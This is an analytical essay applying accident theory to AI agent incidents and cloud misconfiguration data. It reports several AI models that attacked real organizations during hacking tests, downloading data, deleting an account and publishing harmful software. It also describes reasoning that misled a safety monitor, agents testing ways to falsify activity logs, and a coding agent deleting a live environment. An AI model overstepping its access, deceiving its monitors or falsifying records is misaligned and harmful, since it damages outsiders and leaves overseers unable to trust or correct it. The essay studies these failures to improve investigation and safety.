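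It is unclear how impressive these safety records are. Roberts called an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organization still in business would qualify. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and favored Perrow's. According to Perrow, Sagan found that rivalry between groups often prevented learning, and argued that backup devices could do more harm than good. But no accident caused a nuclear explosion, so a defender of high-reliability theory could cite the same near misses as evidence that the defenses worked.

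Leveson's reply is more useful to someone designing a system. She and her colleagues argue that the safe organizations were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing but can't order anything riskier. The researchers also observed the carriers in peacetime, when the navy could postpone flights in bad weather. Their technology had changed slowly over decades, unlike that of AI agents.

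The two sides may also be describing different periods in an organization's life. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) reconcile them along these lines in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. Good practices keep an organization safe at first, but daily work slowly drifts from written procedure. An unusual event may then require close coordination that people are no longer prepared for.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Reason's Swiss cheese model for a different problem, its assumption that failures are random. If each of four barriers misses one error in ten and they fail independently, all four will miss only one error in ten thousand. If they share a weakness, all four could miss as many as one in ten. Knight's reviews never covered the possibility that the router itself might malfunction, and this oversight probably weakened several barriers at once. Reason's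 idea of latent failures allows for a shared cause, since one management decision can weaken many defenses, but the image of randomly moving holes tends to hide it.

### Where an agent sits on Perrow's chart

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged the AI systems of their time to be complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few of them connected one model to another. They expected the coupling to tighten as people combined AI with other systems. They relied on examples and did not measure complexity or coupling. They also used Perrow's theory more loosely than he did. For instance, they wrote that Chernobyl unfolded much as he had outlined, though Perrow denied that it was a normal accident.

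Kroll and colleagues are closer to Leveson. They argue that a model's test scores describe one component and cannot establish that the whole system is safe. They also argue that people usually knew of the risks before major disasters and did not act on them, so they reject the idea that these disasters come from unforeseeable interactions. The PocketOS deletion partly fits this view, since the token's broad scope was easy to discover beforehand.

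An AI agent's place on the chart depends on what it can do. If the furniture wholesaler's assistant only searches documents and drafts replies, it is complex but loosely coupled, like a university. Nobody may understand why it quoted an old delivery policy, but the clerk can correct the draft before sending it. If the assistant can change orders and send emails by itself, it moves toward the nuclear plant's quadrant, although its accidents would be far smaller. Each new integration also makes it more complex.

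Speed tightens coupling mainly when actions take effect immediately and nobody can undo them. The delay that Railway added after the PocketOS deletion loosens the coupling without slowing the agent down. The wholesaler could similarly hold the assistant's outgoing emails for ten minutes. Loosely coupled designs usually have a drawback, and here customers would wait ten minutes longer for a reply.

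Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen, which reduces coupling by making a person approve each operation. Rasmussen's theory suggests this protection will weaken. A clerk who approves eighty harmless changes a day will probably start clicking without reading, and for a long time nothing will go wrong. The wholesaler would do better to ask for confirmation only when an action is hard to reverse, so the clerk sees the screen less often and has more reason to read it.

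Shared credentials make a deployment more complex and more tightly coupled. Suppose the wholesaler's assistant, its invoicing program and a reporting script all use the same account on the order system. When orders start to disappear, the log shows one name for all three. Knight had a similar problem on the morning of its loss, because the account where the trades piled up held positions from several sources and staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. The wholesaler could revoke the shared credential, but that would also stop the invoices, so an administrator might hesitate while more orders disappeared. Separate credentials would let the administrator identify the assistant and cut off only its access.

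A second agent that monitors the assistant could help, but Perrow's warning about safeguards would apply to it too. It would need its own connections to the order system, and if it could also change orders, it could cause accidents itself. A monitor that can only pause the assistant is safer, for much the same reason that any sailor on an aircraft carrier can be allowed to stop a landing.

The wholesaler also has to decide who can stop the assistant. Perrow saw a dilemma in such decisions, because tight coupling requires quick action by people at the top, who can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by people close enough to notice when something is odd. The clerk may be the first to notice the missing orders, but only an administrator can revoke the credential. Giving every clerk a pause button would partly solve this, if pausing is safe. An assistant stopped halfway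 through a task might have changed a delivery date without emailing the customer.

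## Tracing an agent incident back to its organizational causes

Accident theories suggest what an investigator should look for after an assistant deletes live orders, but not the order in which to look. The order matters because people who settle on a cause early tend to collect evidence that fits it. An investigator can reduce this risk by taking five steps in turn:

1. Fix the timeline from primary records.
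2. List what people told the agent and what it could reach.
3. Find out who set each permission, and when.
4. Ask which single change would have prevented the harm.
5. Only then assign a cause.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models during hacking tests are the best case to practise on, because Anthropic published three accounts of them within six weeks and changed its mind during that time. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built the test environments, which were connected to the internet by mistake. In each test, a version of Anthropic's model Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text called the "flag".

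### Fix the timeline

A primary record is made at the time by a system or a participant, such as a transcript of the agent's actions, a network log, or a ticket requesting access. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes spending the first six hours preserving evidence before interpreting it. The proposal is an early draft, but this part seems sound because people who rush to repair a system can easily erase the evidence.

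Anthropic searched its records for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, that OpenAI's own agents had defeated an intended boundary and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began the search and stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, and it had found three incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed had affected three organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed the incidents at the time, and neither had the two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by publication.

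This timeline was incomplete because Anthropic's search of the records, which used an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missing transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Raftari concludes that a clean audit is weak evidence unless the auditor can show that the records were complete.

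Even a complete transcript can contain false entries. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, report that about 7% of the OpenAI agents investigators examined had tested ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they ran. An investigator should therefore also collect logs from systems the agent can't write to.

News reports are a poor substitute for either, partly because a single verb can imply a cause. Axios corrected its story *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make clear that, according to Anthropic, the models had not "escaped".

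### List what people told the agent and what it could reach

The investigator can write this as two columns, the first listing what the models were told. Anthropic told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, and it set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that, in one test, the instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses. Those instructions did not forbid the model from accessing anything else.

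The second column starts with the live internet. It also includes the missing safeguards. Anthropic had left off the ones that block hacking in its released products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Its September analysis added two more entries. In one test, the environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours, so the model couldn't finish its task. In the January test, the model's command for giving up didn't work. The model tried the command when it found that the task had become impossible, and tried to give up seven more times later in the run.

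The investigator has to fill in the second column by testing the environment from the agent's position, for instance by trying to open an outside web page from the same machine. Relying on the prompt or a design document would have produced the wrong entry here, "no internet access". Anthropic now asks its partners to check the environment before every evaluation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has set up the machine wrongly and the agent can reach the internet.

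Four models went through these tests, and they responded differently once their targets looked real:

| Model | What went wrong with the task | What it wrote about the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable and could not quit | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag | Real, but part of the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the real system stopped responding |
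| Mythos 5 | No clear obstacle | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Simulated, then real | It stopped by itself |

Opus 4.7 wrote in all four of its runs that the system was real, and it continued each time. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted a user's account. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing harmful software in a public registry would not be acceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet it could see was probably simulated. It published the software, and 15 outside systems ran it.

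The internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It broke into one company's systems and stopped when it recognized the company's name. In July, Anthropic treated the stop as a hopeful sign because the model was the newest of the three it had then identified. But when researchers restarted the model from the same point many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the attempts. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

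The agent's explanation of its own behavior belongs in neither column. In July, Anthropic accepted the models' statements that they had mistaken the real systems for part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's statements.

Anthropic's researchers had by then tested the explanation Mythos 5 gave. They showed separate copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly made that judgment at only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also interrupted the transcript to ask the model whether its actions might cause real harm. It admitted they might 27% of the time when told that its operators wouldn't read the answer, and 13% of the time otherwise. Anthropic found no evidence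 that the model knew it was being misleading, so it remains unclear whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote.

The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring programs. When the company later ran the program on the Mythos 5 transcript, the program flagged about 1% of the actions. It flagged about half when the model's reasoning was removed. As a similar precaution, a human investigator could read the actions and their results before reading why the agent thought they were acceptable.

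### Find who set each permission, and when

Each entry in the second column needs a person, a date and a reason. For the furniture wholesaler whose "test" connection led to live orders, the entry would list an engineer, a day in March, and a migration as the reason.

Much less is public about Anthropic's case. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the environment. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it. Irregular writes that the connection was unintentional, but also that some tests need internet access to be realistic. Perhaps Irregular's staff had a reason to leave the connection on while Anthropic's staff assumed it was off. Neither company has said who enabled it, when, or what they had agreed. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup with its customers, which suggests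 the old process allowed such a misunderstanding.

Irregular has not published when it checked the fictional target's name or when the real domain was registered. Those dates would also help explain why Opus 4.7 found a real company with that name. Irregular says it usually checks invented names against real companies and websites, but missed this one through "human oversight". It adds that the real domain was not widely known, and that new domains can appear after someone has designed a test. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that these are three different causes and only one can apply. The first two seem compatible, since a hurried check is more likely to miss an obscure domain. But Irregular's proposed remedy, repeating the check before each run, mainly helps if the domain appeared after the original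 check.

The companies also disagree about how many test scenarios had the problem. Irregular traces it to one, while Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. If Anthropic is right, disabling one scenario would not have fixed the problem.

Models from OpenAI and Meta also attacked real targets during Irregular's tests. An Irregular spokesperson called these cases and Anthropic's "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organizations in another Irregular test, though Raftari cautions that the public evidence does not establish a shared technical cause. When models from several developers cause similar harm in one company's environments, those environments are probably part of the explanation.

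Investigators often stop too soon, at the first person who made a mistake. Even if an engineer at Irregular left the connection open, someone also decided how much time to allow for checking and whether a second person had to check. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete evaluations that involve thousands of simulations. It does not blame these deadlines, but an investigator following Rasmussen would ask about them.

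### Ask which single change would have prevented the harm

For each entry in the two columns, the investigator now asks whether the harm would still have occurred if that entry had been different. The imagined change should be small and realistic, because a change like never running the test would have prevented all the harm but explains very little.

Closing the internet connection would almost certainly have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic agrees. This assumes that the models would not have done what OpenAI's agents did and broken through a closed boundary. Anthropic and Irregular could also have tested the connection beforehand or watched the runs live. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

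A working command for giving up would probably have prevented the January incident, because the model tried to give up before it started looking elsewhere. Such a command might also have prevented the research model's incident. Anthropic's researchers cut that model's transcript at chosen points, changed what the model saw, and let it continue. When they added an instruction saying it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

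The effect of clearer instructions is harder to judge, but information about permission seems to have affected Opus 4.7 more than evidence that the company was real. In similar replays, the model acted against the real website about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the company was real made almost no difference, since the model had already concluded that it was. A notice on the site prohibiting access reduced the rate to about 23%, and a firm message from the operator reduced it to zero.

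Mythos 5 responded less well. When it was about to commit to its plan, evidence of a real system made it write more often that the target might be real, in 88% of replays rather than about 11%, but it carried on about as often as before. A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped it in 90% of replays when given immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier.

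That result makes less convincing Anthropic's suggestion in July that Claude probably wouldn't have used the internet at all if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. A prompt comes at the start of a run, and these runs lasted for hundreds or thousands of actions. But the replays began after the model had already started to go wrong, so they can't show whether a clear limit from the start would have prevented that.

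The investigator can also ask whether a different model would have prevented the incident. Anthropic's researchers gave several models the Mythos 5 transcript up to just before the harmful plan began and had each continue it. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, compared with about 85% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and 100% for Opus 5. But Opus 5 almost never held back when given the research model's transcript, so changing the model might have prevented one incident and not the other. The test also covered only one turn, and the replacement models were continuing a transcript that another model had begun.

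This step goes wrong when an investigator stops looking after finding one change that would have prevented the incident. Usually several changes would have, and people tend to favor those that were someone else's responsibility.

### Assign a cause

Anthropic first assigned a cause on 30 July, a week after it began its review, when it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test. On 31 August, Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and recklessness. Its September analysis called the configuration error the proximate cause and the models' misaligned behavior a second failure that the error had exposed.

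The facts about the connection hardly changed in those six weeks. Anthropic changed its judgement because it tested the models' explanations instead of accepting them. It deserves credit for publishing the correction, though it gave its first judgement before doing the work needed to support one.

The incident can be both a misconfiguration and an AI failure, because the harm required both. The models couldn't have attacked real organizations if the connection had been closed, and the open connection would have harmed nobody if the models had stayed away from systems they had no permission to access. Finding a second cause doesn't reduce the blame for the first, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them.

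In a test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, so there was no mistaken connection. The model still deceived a real software developer and tried to get harmful code into a real project. Its willingness to harm outsiders evidently didn't depend on Irregular's error. Irregular wrote that its own incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model's behavior, but that is hard to reconcile with how differently the models behaved in Anthropic's replays.

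A model's behavior can have organizational causes too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and it released the version trained without them, which employees found much more usable. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior. In a later experiment, a version with more such training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model. An investigator who recorded only "AI failure" would miss the release decision, which was an organizational choice, as was the test setup.

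No outsider tricked the models, and the organizations' arrangements were a cause of the incidents. It is less clear whether the models' goals were at fault. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, but it also found that the models pursued the exercise recklessly.

Outside readers have divided the blame differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner had built all the tests. Lu and Bengio classify the open connection as a failure of the system around the model, and the failure to stop as a failure of both the system and the model, because a better model or an outside control could have ended the run. Their classification seems more useful because it separates the failures within an incident instead of giving the whole incident one label. But both accounts depend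 on what the companies published.

Under its September agreement with Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR proposal that would also let outside investigators run the models and search the training data. This investigation is separate from METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's August risk report and whose publication Anthropic had the right to veto.

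### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one region in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI.

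Outsiders can't reconstruct much of the timeline because Amazon hasn't published its internal review of the outage. That leaves a company statement and accounts from anonymous employees, which disagree even about how many incidents there were. Employees described a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false, but it also told reporters that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something broke that customers never saw.

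Nobody has published what the engineers asked Kiro to do. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also said that, by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action. Presumably someone either approved the deletion or had changed that setting, and an investigator would want to know which.

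An investigation that stops at "user error" can miss the organizational causes of an incident. The phrase seems to refer to the engineer who used Kiro, but someone else may have set up the role that granted the access. According to the Financial Times, AWS normally required a second person to approve changes to a live system, but someone had made it possible to skip that approval. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers had set a target for 80% of employees to use Kiro every week. There is no evidence that the target influenced this engineer, but an investigation should examine that kind of pressure.

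A narrower role, a second approval, or a less drastic choice by Kiro would probably have prevented the outage. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and the permissions would have allowed it. But to support its "not AI" claim, Amazon would also need evidence that an engineer working by hand would have chosen to delete the environment.

The employees' complaint was also partly about the organization. One told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". That employee blamed the decision to let Kiro work alone, and a badly configured role could also have contributed. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so a second person now has a chance to catch a bad decision by an engineer or an agent.

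### The advice from Meta's internal agent

In March 2026, an AI agent inside Meta answered an employee's question on an internal forum. Another engineer followed the advice and accidentally widened access to an internal system. For about two hours, engineers could see code, business plans and user-related data without authorization. Meta classified the incident as "Sev 1", a label for serious incidents. This account comes from Basckeira's *An AI Agent Caused a Data Breach at Meta*, a second-hand source that may not be fully reliable. For example, it dates the 13-hour AWS outage to the previous week, although the outage happened in December.

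Basckeira also contradicts himself on whether anyone invoked the agent. He first writes that nobody did, and later that it had the permissions of "the invoking engineer". If nobody invoked the agent, someone must have set it up to answer forum questions unasked, and the investigator should find out who and why. If an engineer did invoke it, the investigator should ask whether that engineer wanted a public answer and who had allowed the agent to post one.

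Basckeira argues that giving agents their own narrow permissions would have prevented the incident. But by his account the agent only posted an answer, and the engineer who trusted it made the harmful change. Narrower permissions would have helped only if they had stopped the agent from posting. Requiring a second approval for changes to access rights might have worked better, since it could also catch harmful changes based on bad advice from a colleague or an outdated wiki page. An investigator who listed only the agent's credentials would overlook this remedy, because the engineer made the change with their own permissions.

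## What cloud misconfiguration data can and cannot tell us

An investigation can show why one agent caused harm, but not how often such accidents happen. Most companies haven't used agents long enough to have a useful record. Cloud services, which rent out computers and storage over the internet, are much older, and their customers make similar mistakes in their settings, called misconfigurations. They leave storage open to strangers or give accounts unnecessary access, and then forget they did so.

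### How Verizon counts errors

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is the 19th edition of a yearly study of security incidents by the telecommunications company Verizon. Almost a hundred contributors, such as forensic firms, police forces and insurers, supplied anonymized cases. Verizon converts the cases into VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, so that it can compare them.

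A VERIS record has four main parts: who caused the event, what they did, what was affected, and how it was affected. The possible actions are hacking, malware, social (deception), misuse, physical, environmental and error. An error is anything someone did, or left undone, incorrectly or inadvertently. The effect can be a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning roughly that someone saw the data, changed it, or made it unavailable.

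VERIS can describe an accident with no attacker. After the furniture wholesaler's assistant deleted live orders through a connection labelled "test", an analyst could record the actor as an insider, the action as an error, the asset as a server and the affected attribute as availability. The insider would presumably be the engineer who had redirected the connection. The assistant would have no obvious place in the record, because VERIS classes actors as outsiders, insiders or business partners.

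Verizon calls this kind of event an incident but not a breach. An incident harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it counts as a breach only if data is confirmed to have been disclosed to someone unauthorized. Most of Verizon's well-known percentages are shares of breaches, so they exclude this kind of event.

The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon puts 1,757 incidents in the pattern "Miscellaneous Errors", 1,750 of them breaches. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives the pattern's share of all breaches in the last three editions, which can be combined with the total number of breaches in each:

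| Edition | Breaches studied | Share in the error pattern | Error breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,626 | 25% | about 2,660 |
| 2025 | 12,195 | 12% | about 1,460 |
| 2026 | 22,624 | 8% | 1,750 |

Between the last two editions, errors' share of the total fell by a third, but their number rose by about a fifth. The total nearly doubled, partly because Verizon expanded its bulk collection of data on extortion campaigns and ransomware (malicious software that locks up a victim's data). Adding thousands of attacks lowers errors' share even if people make as many errors as before.

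The high share in the 2024 edition is also doubtful. Verizon counted about five times as many error breaches that year as the year before, and its *Miscellaneous Errors* partly attributes the increase to the generosity of data contributors. The fall from 25% to 8% therefore mostly reflects changes in who sent Verizon data and does not prove that companies became more careful.

The most common error in the 2026 edition was misdelivery, or sending data to the wrong person. Misconfiguration came second and loss third, with publishing errors close behind. Verizon describes a misconfiguration as putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls, and a publishing error as placing private data on a public server. In the 2024 edition, misdelivery made up more than half of the errors and misconfiguration about 10%.

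Misconfiguration accounts for a small share of the breaches Verizon recorded. Misdelivery was more common in 2026, so if few breaches involved both, misconfiguration accounted for at most about half of the error breaches, or under 4% of all breaches.

Even a precise share of breaches would not measure a company's risk. In an appendix to the 2026 edition, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading "ransomware was present in 48% of breaches" as a 48% chance of an attack. The same applies to errors. To estimate how often misconfigurations cause breaches, a researcher would also need to know how many organizations had a misconfiguration but no breach, and that number can't be derived from Verizon's data.

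### Exposure, attack and accident

People use "misconfiguration" for a bad setting that merely exists, for one that an attacker exploits, and for one that does harm by itself. Statistics on one of these can be badly misleading about the others.

In one case of exposure without proven misuse, Microsoft's AI researchers published some AI models on GitHub with a link for downloading them from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The link contained a shared access signature token, a credential that works for anyone who has the link. The token gave full control over an entire storage account, including permission to change and delete files, although the researchers could have limited it to reading the model files.

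The security company Wiz found the link in June 2023. Wiz reported that the account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' workstations that contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. An attacker could also have replaced the models with files that ran malicious code on the computers of people who downloaded them. The link had been public since July 2020, and in October 2021 somebody had extended its expiry date to 2051.

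Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it. When the companies disclosed the case in September 2023, Microsoft said no customer data had been exposed, and neither company reported any misuse. But the token had been public for nearly three years, and Wiz pointed out that Azure customers had to turn on detailed storage logs themselves. Wiz also noted that Azure kept no list of these tokens, so administrators couldn't look up which ones existed.

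According to the FBI's criminal complaint, a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One let an outsider run commands in the part of Amazon's cloud that the bank rented. In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, used this weakness to get the credentials of the firewall's account. The account could list and copy the bank's stored files, which a firewall would not normally need to do. Thompson took data on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada, and a jury convicted her in 2022.

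Capital One's loss involved an attacker, but it also had an organizational cause. A US banking regulator fined the bank $80 million over its handling of risk in the cloud. Limiting the permissions of the firewall's account would probably have prevented most of the damage, as limiting the token's permissions might have at PocketOS. But the bank's settings could do harm only if an attacker exploited them, while the damage at PocketOS happened without an attack.

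Verizon reports only insiders as the actors in its error pattern, so a case like Capital One's would fall under another pattern. The remaining cases are exposures that nobody is known to have attacked, and their harm is often hard to measure. Verizon writes that security researchers most often discover the misconfigurations and then try to notify the owners. It does not know how often someone with bad intentions had already copied the data. A strict analyst might count the Microsoft case as a breach because Wiz saw the files, even though Wiz's finding led Microsoft to fix the exposure.

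Some misconfigurations cause harm without an attacker or anyone else finding them. The permission change at Cloudflare in November 2025 took down customers' websites within minutes of reaching the database, because the company's own machines acted on the result. Verizon would not count this as a breach, because nobody saw data they shouldn't have.

Research on outages covers such cases better than breach data. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi et al., 2016) covers 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015, using news stories and the companies' own reports. These sources gave no cause for more than half of the outages. Among the identified causes, upgrades made up about 16% and configuration problems about 10%, while attacks were less common than either. These outages were serious enough to make the news, so the percentages may not hold for small ones.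 Many outages also fit several categories. One careful researcher might well classify Cloudflare's outage by its permission change and another by its oversized file.

### Figures from IBM and the Cloud Security Alliance

IBM's yearly report on the cost of data breaches gives errors a much larger role than Verizon's does. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the study for IBM. The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and the breaches cost an average of $4.99 million, according to IBM (2026). Malicious attacks caused 55% of the breaches, human error 23% and IT failure 22%, according to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge*. In the previous edition, the shares were 51%, 26% and 23%, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity*.

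In IBM's study, 45% of breaches apparently started without a malicious attack, while only 8% of those in Verizon's fell into the error pattern. Some of the gap comes from how each company gathered cases. IBM studies about 600 organizations a year and counts every cause among them, whereas Verizon adds attacks to its data in bulk. IBM also has a separate category for "IT failure", which has no direct equivalent among VERIS's actions. IBM's percentages add up to 100, so each breach seems to get a single cause, and it is unclear where a case like Capital One's would go. Neither 8% nor 45% is a good estimate of the share of security failures that lack an attacker.

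Verizon's finding of a "human element" in 62% of breaches is even easier to misuse than the previous two numbers. It includes breaches in which attackers deceived someone, so it is not an error rate.

IBM also found that more than 20% of the organizations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, and that cloud misconfigurations were a cause in 27% of these breaches. This figure probably covers misconfigurations that attackers used, since "targeted" implies an attacker. The sample is also small, because 20% of 602 organizations is about 120, and 27% of that is about 32. The finding supports checking the settings around an AI system, but it can't show how often those settings cause harm without an attacker.

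IBM's figures can't show a very long trend. According to its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), cloud misconfiguration wasn't a category ten years earlier. A researcher comparing the two periods would have to separate the growth in misconfigurations from the growth of the cloud and the effect of starting to count them.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ranked identity and access management first in its *Top Threats to Cloud Computing Survey Report 2026* (2026). "Misconfiguration and inadequate change control" fell to fifth, from first in 2024. According to Campus Technology's *CSA's Top Cloud Threats* (2026), the ranking comes from a survey in which 507 security professionals judged 23 issues, so it reflects expert concern rather than the number of incidents.

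The fall to fifth place may mean very little. The top issue scored 7.95 and the eleventh 7.45, according to THE Journal's *CSA Names Identity, AI Top Cloud Threats* (2026). The top category, identity, also includes misconfigured trust relationships and excessive permissions, which many people would call misconfigurations. A respondent worried about a token like Crane's at PocketOS would probably have voted for identity. The Alliance cautions against directly matching entries in its 2024 and 2026 rankings.

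Categories have overlapped before. The 2024 list had separate entries for misconfiguration, accidental data disclosure and unauthenticated resource sharing, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Leaving a storage folder open to the public could fall under all three.

The Alliance's use of "breach" is also broader than Verizon's. Cloud Security Alliance's *What We Can Learn from the 2024 CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) discusses the outage as one of eight "security breaches". In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed Windows computers around the world, but nobody stole data. Including the outage makes sense in a study of how organizations fail, but the Alliance's breaches can't be added to Verizon's.

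### Is nearly every cloud failure the customer's fault?

Security vendors and consultants often repeat a forecast that 99% of cloud security failures are the customer's fault, which seems to go back to a list of predictions by Gartner. Because the figure is not a measurement, it is not strong evidence that organizations' own arrangements cause most of the harm.

Gartner (2015) predicted that "95 percent of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault" through 2020. Its reason was that only a small percentage of security incidents affecting companies in the cloud had come from weaknesses that were the provider's fault. But it didn't state that percentage, provide a dataset or define "fault".

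Gartner later extended the prediction's date and then raised its figure. Gartner (2018) predicted at least 95% through 2022. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight*, a vendor's page, quotes a Gartner prediction of at least 99% through 2023. By October 2019, more than a year before the original prediction's end date, the forecast was 99% through 2025, according to Panetta's *Is the Cloud Secure?* (2019) on Gartner's website. Gartner doesn't appear to have published a count that would show whether any version came true.

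Others then treated the forecast as a finding. In Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021), a former analyst writes that the 99% figure "feels right" and proposes accepting it as a description of reality. IBM's *Cloud security evolution* quotes it in a discussion of user error. Repetition by well-known companies makes the number look better supported, but they all got it from Gartner.

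The prediction could still be roughly right. A cloud provider secures its own buildings and machines, while customers control thousands of settings, so customers have more chances to make mistakes. But calling a mistake the customer's fault can obscure the provider's part in it. Security Boulevard uses the same forecast to argue that something needs fixing, and asks whether the people who built a cloud service or those who use it are better equipped to deal with its difficulties. Counting PocketOS alone as at fault would have given Railway no reason to make deletions by programs reversible.

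The forecast is also about security failures. It doesn't cover ordinary outages, and many of those start inside the provider, as Cloudflare's did.

### Applying the record to agents

Cloud misconfigurations and agent accidents have similar causes. The Microsoft token, the Capital One firewall and the PocketOS token all had more access than they needed, and all worked for their intended purposes without trouble. Whoever extended the Microsoft token's expiry date to 2051 presumably wanted the download link to keep working, and it did.

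Verizon's data on repairs may be the most useful part for anyone managing agents. A research partner measured how long problems stayed open in suppliers' cloud accounts. Half of the problems with multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, were fixed within about a month. Fixing half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. Verizon explains that companies generally agree they should require a second login step, but have trouble deciding which permissions are excessive. It considers a fully informed decision about least privilege, which means granting only the permissions that are needed, almost impossible under normal time pressure.

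Choosing an agent's permissions is at least as hard as configuring a firewall, because an agent's tasks are less predictable. An agent's excess permissions could therefore plausibly last eight months, though the data don't measure this. The eight-month figure comes from only 354 cases, compared with 7,513 for the login problems, and it combines permission problems with weak passwords.

Taking eight months to fix a bad permission is probably more dangerous when an agent holds it. An open storage folder causes no harm until somebody finds it. Suppose strangers have a 1% chance of finding it on any given day. The chance that they find it is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%, within 30 days and about 91% within 240 days. Suppose instead that an agent does 200 tasks a day, and each has a one in a thousand chance of leading it to misuse a permission it shouldn't have. The chance of misuse within a week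 is 1 − 0.999^1400, or about 75%.

These rates are invented, and an agent with few tasks could easily be safer than a popular storage folder. The folder's risk grows with how hard outsiders search, while the agent's grows with how much work people give it. An excess permission that causes no accidents while ten employees test an agent may cause one after a thousand start using it.

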